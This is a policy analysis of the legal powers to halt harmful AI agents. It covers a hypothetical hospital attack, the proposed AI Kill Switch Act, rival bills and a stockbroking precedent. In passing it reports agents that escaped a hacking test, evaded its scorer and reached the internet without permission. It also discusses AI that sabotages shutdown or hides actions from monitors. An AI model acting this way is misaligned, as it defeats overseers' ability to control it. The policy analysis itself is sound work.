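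Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to interrupt the model. A report could still lead an official to call the company or another agency. But Perez cites two legal writers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who warn that the information may stay inside state offices with limited authority and expertise.

The definition is also open to dispute because it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, and they evaded the test's automated scorer. A developer might say that the exclusion covers this case, and an official might answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

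California's AI Transparency Act does compel a stop, but for a much smaller danger. A company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The licensee must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The Act has no equivalent rule for a licensee whose agent is breaking into other people's computers.

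### An attack on a hospital

Suppose an AI agent running on a rented server is attacking a hospital. It has locked the records nurses use to check which drugs each patient needs. The customer renting the server wrote the agent's program himself and pays another company for access to a closed model. The hospital's security staff trace the attack to a cloud provider's network address, but they don't know the customer's name or which model he is using.

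The table assumes that the hospital, the customer and both hosting providers are in the same jurisdiction. It covers the AI laws described above and, for the United States, sanctions and export controls.

| Jurisdiction | What an authority could order | Can it order the cloud provider to act? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The model provider to restrict or withdraw the model | No | No tested timetable |
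| Korea | An emergency shutdown, because patients are in danger | Unclear | At once, if the recipient has the means |
| Vietnam | A temporary suspension of the AI system | Unclear | When the agency finds it necessary; no fixed deadline |
| China | The model provider to suspend its service | Not under the AI measures | Normally after a refusal to correct, sooner in a serious case |
| United States | Companies to cut off a sanctioned person; technology suppliers to stop a restricted export | Yes, if the customer is under sanctions | Hours after an order, but only once officials know whom it covers |

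In the EU, the Commission could not act until someone had identified the model, and withdrawing it would affect every other customer, perhaps including the hospital. A national authority would struggle to use Article 79, because an agent built for attacks does not obviously break any rule that already applies to it. If the authority did find a breach, the attacker could have up to 15 working days to correct it. The duty to suspend under Article 26(5) is not yet in force, and it would not help if it were, because the attacker would be the one required to suspend the agent.

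Korean officials would be in a better position. The danger to patients satisfies the test in Article 60, and the health minister would not need to wait for another department. But the article covers people who develop or use "intelligent information technology" or provide services based on it, and a cloud provider could argue that it only rents out a computer. An order to the model provider would fit the law better, but someone would first have to identify that provider. The power would not apply if the agent were copying patients' records without endangering anyone's life or body.

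Vietnam's agency could treat the locked records as a serious incident and require a suspension. It would also be unsure whom to order, since the agent's developer is the attacker. In China, the model provider could suspend the customer's account on its own initiative as soon as it learned of the attack. That would do far less damage than a regulator's order to suspend the whole service.

American officials could rely on sanctions if the attacker were already on the sanctions list, because the cloud provider could not legally serve him. If he were an unlisted American in Ohio, export controls would not apply, and officials would be unlikely to use sanctions. SB 53 might lead to a report within 24 hours, but only if the model's developer had discovered an incident that met the law's definition.

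If the hospital were in Lyon and everything else stayed in Ohio, the Commission could order the model provider to withdraw the model from the EU market, but that might not stop a customer in Ohio from using it. The Mondaq article raises this doubt about AI that runs outside the EU and does harm inside it.

Police and courts may be able to act under general criminal or civil law in any of these places, for example by seizing the server or ordering the cloud provider to disconnect it. How fast they could act depends on national procedure and on how soon an officer or judge can review the evidence.

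The quickest lawful way to stop an agent may be for an official to telephone its cloud provider and ask. This needs no order, because terms like those of AWS already let a provider suspend a dangerous customer. If the provider wants more proof than a network address, the agent will keep running while the hospital looks for that proof.

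## Proposed duties, powers and safeguards

If an AI agent attacks a hospital, an official can only ask the agent's cloud provider to act. To require action, the official would need the power to issue a *stop order*, a binding instruction from a public authority to restrict or halt a system. The most detailed American proposal for such a power is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced on 23 July 2026.

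### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The sponsors' 13 July draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses two financial thresholds to determine whom the bill covers. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offers it to others through an API or a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

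Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", which resembles the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper.

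The secretary could issue a stop order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident, and each counts only if it happens outside structured testing.

| Covered incident | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No |
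| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| Concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The secretary would then verify this, for example by inspection, and report to Congress.

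A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide, so an answer could come as late as a week after the order. The order would stay in force throughout, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not respond in time. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

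A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. The larger fine would far exceed the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the threshold of $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would make about $137 million a day, so defying an order for a week would cost it about one day's revenue. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which might worry such a company more.

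One clause could badly weaken the duty. Under it, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late form or a faulty log, but if a company's shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, the company could argue that the failure was also a technical defect and that it had 30 days to fix it.

### Whether the bill would reach the incidents behind it

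According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face attack and by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The bill's text only partly supports this claim.

The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, but three of the four kinds of incident do not require harm. If an agent began hiding its actions from a monitor, the secretary could order a stop before the agent broke into anything. Officials could not act on a danger that someone had only predicted. They did so in June, after the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but the emergency power probably would not have applied then because nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown.

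Fable 5 might also have fallen below the revenue threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the $500 million as revenue from "a model". Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its release and had earned nothing in 2025. On that reading, every new model would fall outside the Act at least until the year after its release. If revenue from a company's older models also counts, this gap disappears. The secretary could settle the question by rule, but settling it in the Act would be safer.

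The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the power. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left once they were inside another company's servers. That is a good argument about red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might include an evaluation that has gone wrong.

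Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another obstacle, since the bill covers systems a company offers to others and the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released. A drafter could remove both doubts by covering unreleased models and limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

An order would have achieved little in July anyway, because nobody yet knew whose agents they were. The bill's duty to report incidents could have helped more. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and a report within 15 days would have arrived by mid-June, about a month before the attack. But the company would have had to treat the behaviour as a covered incident, which the testing exclusion discourages. The 15-day deadline is also far too long for an attack already under way.

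The bill also doesn't make clear whether it covers agents that serve a criminal. The attacker in the hospital example wants his agent to lock the drug records, while the company that developed the model does not. The bill refers to a goal that the "developer or operator" did not intend, but it doesn't define "operator". If the operator is the company that runs the model, the attack counts as loss of control. If the operator is the attacker, a lawyer could argue that the agent did what its operator intended.

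### Which cloud providers it would reach

A cloud provider that resells a covered model could fall under the bill if it earned enough from the model. A provider that only rents out the server on which an agent's program runs probably would not, because it does not operate the AI system. The same seems true if the customer runs an open-weight model on that server. Perez also reads the power as directed at whoever operates the technology, not at companies that supply computing power.

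The rules might cover some software companies that cannot comply. Suppose a firm earns $600 million a year from an office assistant built on another company's model. Because it operates a system that incorporates a covered technology, it may have to be able to stop inference. The firm can stop sending requests, but only the model provider can stop inference for the model as a whole. A sensible rule would make each company responsible for stopping what it controls.

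Leaving out the servers matters because an agent can change models. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen argues that if one model provider cuts off the program that runs an agent, the program can switch to a second provider and then to a model from abroad. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. That may be true of a program with copies on many computers, but an ordinary agent on one rented server stops when the cloud provider stops the server. His argument therefore supports a power over cloud providers as well as model providers.

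California came close to creating such a duty in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down training, the model itself and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run models.

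The cluster duty would have given officials a second company to call if a developer refused to act. It would not have helped in the hospital case, because one rented server has far less computing power than the amount that triggered the duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 is open to the same objection because of its $100 million threshold.

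### The rival proposals

The other proposals differ mainly in who makes the decision. The table gives the latest reported position of each.

| Proposal | Main content | Who could order a stop | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to keep the means to stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Duty to install a kill switch | The company alone | The Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
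| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits and incident reports | Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee in September; under revision in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidance on finding and controlling agents | Nobody | Announced on 9 September, not introduced by 16 September |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal charters for AI companies | Federal inspectors | A framework in November |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that he wanted the companies, not the federal government, to control the switch. This avoids giving the government a new power, but a company could keep a dangerous agent running when the harm would fall on strangers. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's request to fast-track the bill because he feared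 that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected because another study could delay action.

The thresholds in H.R. 9917 address part of Paul's objection, because a small company that makes prescription-checking software would not have to build anything. But its software could still fail if it depended on a model that the secretary ordered a larger company to shut down, so a hospital using the software would need a fallback.

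The FRONTIER Act would let officials act earlier than H.R. 9917 would. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). WLRN describes this as a power over development, so it might not help against a customer's agent. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). His co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revised text had not appeared as of 26 November.

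The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The guidelines could make it faster to find the company able to stop an agent, though they would not create a power to stop one.

Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for a charter under which a company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. A cloud provider without its own model would have less reason to protect a model from a stop order. But OpenAI can trace a research job quickly because it both assigns the job's number and runs the model, whereas separate companies would have to exchange that information.

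State governments can also set terms as customers. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered officials on 23 September to develop safeguards for buying AI and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Such a contract term would protect the state's own services without giving the state power over anyone else's agent. In California, Newsom's order of 18 September set up an expert panel. In the United Kingdom, supporters of an emergency shutdown power have proposed it as an amendment instead of a separate law.

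H.R. 9917 has the most momentum of the shutdown bills. In November, House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, which he takes up in January. He wants lawmakers to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or he would have to reintroduce it. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has also backed requiring kill switches, though he opposes a pause in AI development because China would not join one. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Those voters may not support letting the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when a company must use it.

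### Perez's reform in two layers

Perez would give officials a broader power than any of these bills would, and attach more conditions to it. One layer of his reform is meant to make stops work, and the other limits the damage when they fail.

He would first require every company that controls a stop point to keep it usable. Before an agent goes into service, the companies involved would agree on a binding plan for interrupting it. In the shop's case, the plan would set out what the model provider, the cloud provider and the payment company must each do. A plan for every small agent would mean a lot of paperwork, so a drafter might let hosts use a standard plan for low-risk ones.

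Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain the Conficker worm, which spread between computers from November 2008. Their coalition could not force a member to act, and any member under pressure could leave. Perez wants legal duties partly for that reason.

In an emergency, the agency that oversees an AI system could order cloud providers, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. It could do so only when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. In each order, the agency would have to give its reasons, limit disruption to other users, and state what must happen before service resumes and who must certify it. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was still necessary.

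This would be much better for the hospital. Officials could order the cloud provider to stop the server at a particular network address before they knew the attacker's name or which model he was using. They would not have to wait for ten deaths or take a widely used model away from everyone else.

Someone could also abuse this power by forging a stop order to shut down a competitor or a hospital. Perez would therefore require hosts to authenticate each order and check that its issuer has the authority to give it. The agent must not be able to decide whether the order binds it or to disable the mechanism that carries it out.

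Officials also need evidence that doesn't come only from the company whose product they might stop. Perez proposes three changes to the EU rules for high-risk systems:

- The deployer would get access to the seller's records of how it tested the system.
- The deployer would report a serious incident to the authority and the seller at the same time, instead of telling the seller first.
- Credible evidence from a deployer would oblige the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

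He would also give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but these promises rest on contract, not law. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. Participation is voluntary, and the organisations cannot compel a company to give them access.

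The second layer assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment controlled by an agent would need a marked manual switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. For hospitals, this would include having enough staff and paper records to sort patients by urgency. All three would also keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them, so that the hospital could consult its copy of the drug records while the police looked for the attacker.

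Perez would also delay some irreversible actions so that a person has time to intervene. Suppose the payment company held every refund for a day. If the shop's agent wrongly approved 300 refunds of £35, the shop could cancel them and keep £10,500. Customers with valid claims would also wait an extra day, so a drafter might apply the delay only above a certain daily total. The delay works even if nobody can find the agent's host, which makes it one of the strongest parts of the reform.

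### A working precedent in stockbroking

Brokers already have to control programs that act on their customers' behalf. Trading firms used to send orders to American exchanges through a broker's connection, sometimes without the broker checking them. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to screen orders before they reach the exchange.

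The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster. The broker must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

A similar rule could require hosts to cap an agent's calls by default and give each agent its own credential. A payment company could likewise cap spending and question repeated payments. Applying these limits would not require judging what an agent intends. The check for duplicates among the wholesaler's kettle orders would belong in the ordering system, where the orders are visible.

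The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading program on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still ran an old function that no longer kept track of how much it had bought or sold. While handling 212 small customer orders, the program sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

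Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, giving staff 30 minutes to review an alarm would cost $300 million. Preset limits work faster because nobody has to decide anything during the emergency.

Knight's staff had received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the emergency, employees removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault. In 2013 the SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate and fined it $12 million, in the agency's first case under the rule. Because a legal duty to have controls had not ensured that they worked, a stop law would need to require regular tests as well as written plans.

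The comparison with hosts fails in several respects:

- An order to buy shares has a price and a quantity that a program can check. A request to a model may be ordinary language, and its danger may depend on what the agent does with the answer.
- A broker may have to cover a customer's failed trades, so the limits protect its own money. A model provider does not automatically pay for damage to an outsider.
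- Orders must pass through a broker to reach the exchange, while an agent can change model providers or run an open-weight model.
- Exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but nobody can cancel the theft of patients' records.

The rule therefore suits payment companies and ordering systems better than model providers. But a model provider can still count calls, and it can cap them without a perfect way to recognise dangerous text.

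### What should trigger an order

A law could let officials act after an incident, before an imminent one, or when a company breaks a rule. Requiring an incident makes mistakes less likely because officials must point to something that happened. Acting before an imminent incident can prevent the damage, but it relies on predictions by officials who may know little about the model. A breach of a rule is easier to prove, but an agent can do great damage without breaking an AI rule.

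The same test need not apply to every measure. Stopping one server for a day, for example, does much less harm than withdrawing a model from millions of people, so it can require less evidence.

| Evidence | Strongest measure | Limit before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report that an attack is under way | Pause one account or server | 24 hours |
| Records that link the account or server to the attack | Suspend it | 14 days |
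| Proof of serious danger that narrower measures cannot contain | Withdraw the model | 14 days, with a judge's approval |

H.R. 9917 has no such scale and measures proportionality only against the incident. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency section does not repeat that requirement. A better clause would require officials to weigh the danger against the harm a shutdown would do to users.

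### Who should decide, and for how long

Letting the company decide whether to halt an agent is fastest, and the company usually understands the system best. But it may give its own losses more weight than other people's. A minister can act in the public interest and answer to elected representatives, but may also use the power against a company for political reasons. This is a serious civil liberties objection in the United States, where a court has found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it. A judge is more independent but may take too long to stop an agent that makes several requests a second.

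A duty officer at a specialist agency could order a short pause, and a judge could then decide whether to extend it. The agency would need staff available at all hours and current contact details for each host. It would also need people who can tell whether a server belongs to an attacker or to a customer whose login the attacker has stolen.

Governments must also decide whether states should have this power. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate about state and federal AI law in general. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warns that differing state rules could be especially costly for small businesses and drive some services out of certain states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants federal law to match the strongest state protections. The industry's case is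 strong for emergency orders, because a state that shut down a model's servers would cut off users in the other 49 states. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad federal preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

A time limit prevents an emergency order from becoming permanent just because nobody reconsiders it. Allowing renewal keeps the order from expiring before the model is safe, since a repair can take weeks, as it did for Fable 5. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so under a 14-day limit it would have had to justify renewing them once. H.R. 9917 includes neither a time limit nor conditions for a restart.

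### Appeals and the cost of mistakes

An appeal should not suspend an order automatically, because an attacker could then keep his agent running by appealing. This means an innocent customer would suffer while waiting for a decision. Under the procedure in H.R. 9917, only the covered company could ask for reconsideration or petition the court. The wholesaler with 40 workflows would have no right to do either, though a week without its model could leave it with 28,000 agent sessions to handle by hand.

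The law could give affected customers a review by a person at the agency, separate from and faster than a court challenge. The reviewer would consider only whether the agency had identified the right account and whether a narrower measure would be enough. If the agency had mistaken a wholesaler for a fraudster, it could correct the error within a day. Broader objections to the order would go to court.

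Hosts may also hesitate to stop an agent voluntarily if they fear the customer will sue. Legal protection for good-faith stops would make them more willing to act when an official calls about the hospital. But blanket protection would also make it easier to cut off small customers without checking. A fair compromise would protect a host only if it had reasonable evidence, chose the narrowest measure available, promptly told any innocent customer and reviewed the decision on request.

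Compensation is a separate matter because a host can act reasonably and still cause a customer serious losses. If the wholesaler needed 80 temporary workers at £120 a day to replace its agents, a mistaken stop would cost it £9,600 a day. Paying such claims from public funds would give officials a reason to choose narrow measures, but it might also make them too cautious and would attract fraudulent claims. The fund could pay only customers whom a review had cleared, up to a fixed limit, and without charging the official's own agency. H.R. 9917 provides neither compensation nor protection from customers' lawsuits.

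### Audits and public records

Under H.R. 9917, the government would inspect a company after a stop order to verify that it had obeyed. Such inspections are useful, but they would come too late to find out that a switch does not work. An independent auditor could test the switch every year by stopping a few agents and checking that the others keep running. Industry may object to the cost and to letting outsiders near valuable models, though the auditor could watch a test account lose access without needing the model's weights. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for advanced AI from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast.

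Publishing the audits in full could show attackers what to target. H.R. 9917 instead exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Companies may report more candidly if their reports stay private, but the public then cannot judge whether officials use the power well. The agency could publish figures after a short delay, including how many orders it issued, how many accounts each order affected, how long the orders lasted and how many proved mistaken.

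Statistics on stops should include informal requests. Otherwise officials could keep a stop out of the statistics by phoning the provider and asking it to halt the agent under its own terms of service, as they can now.
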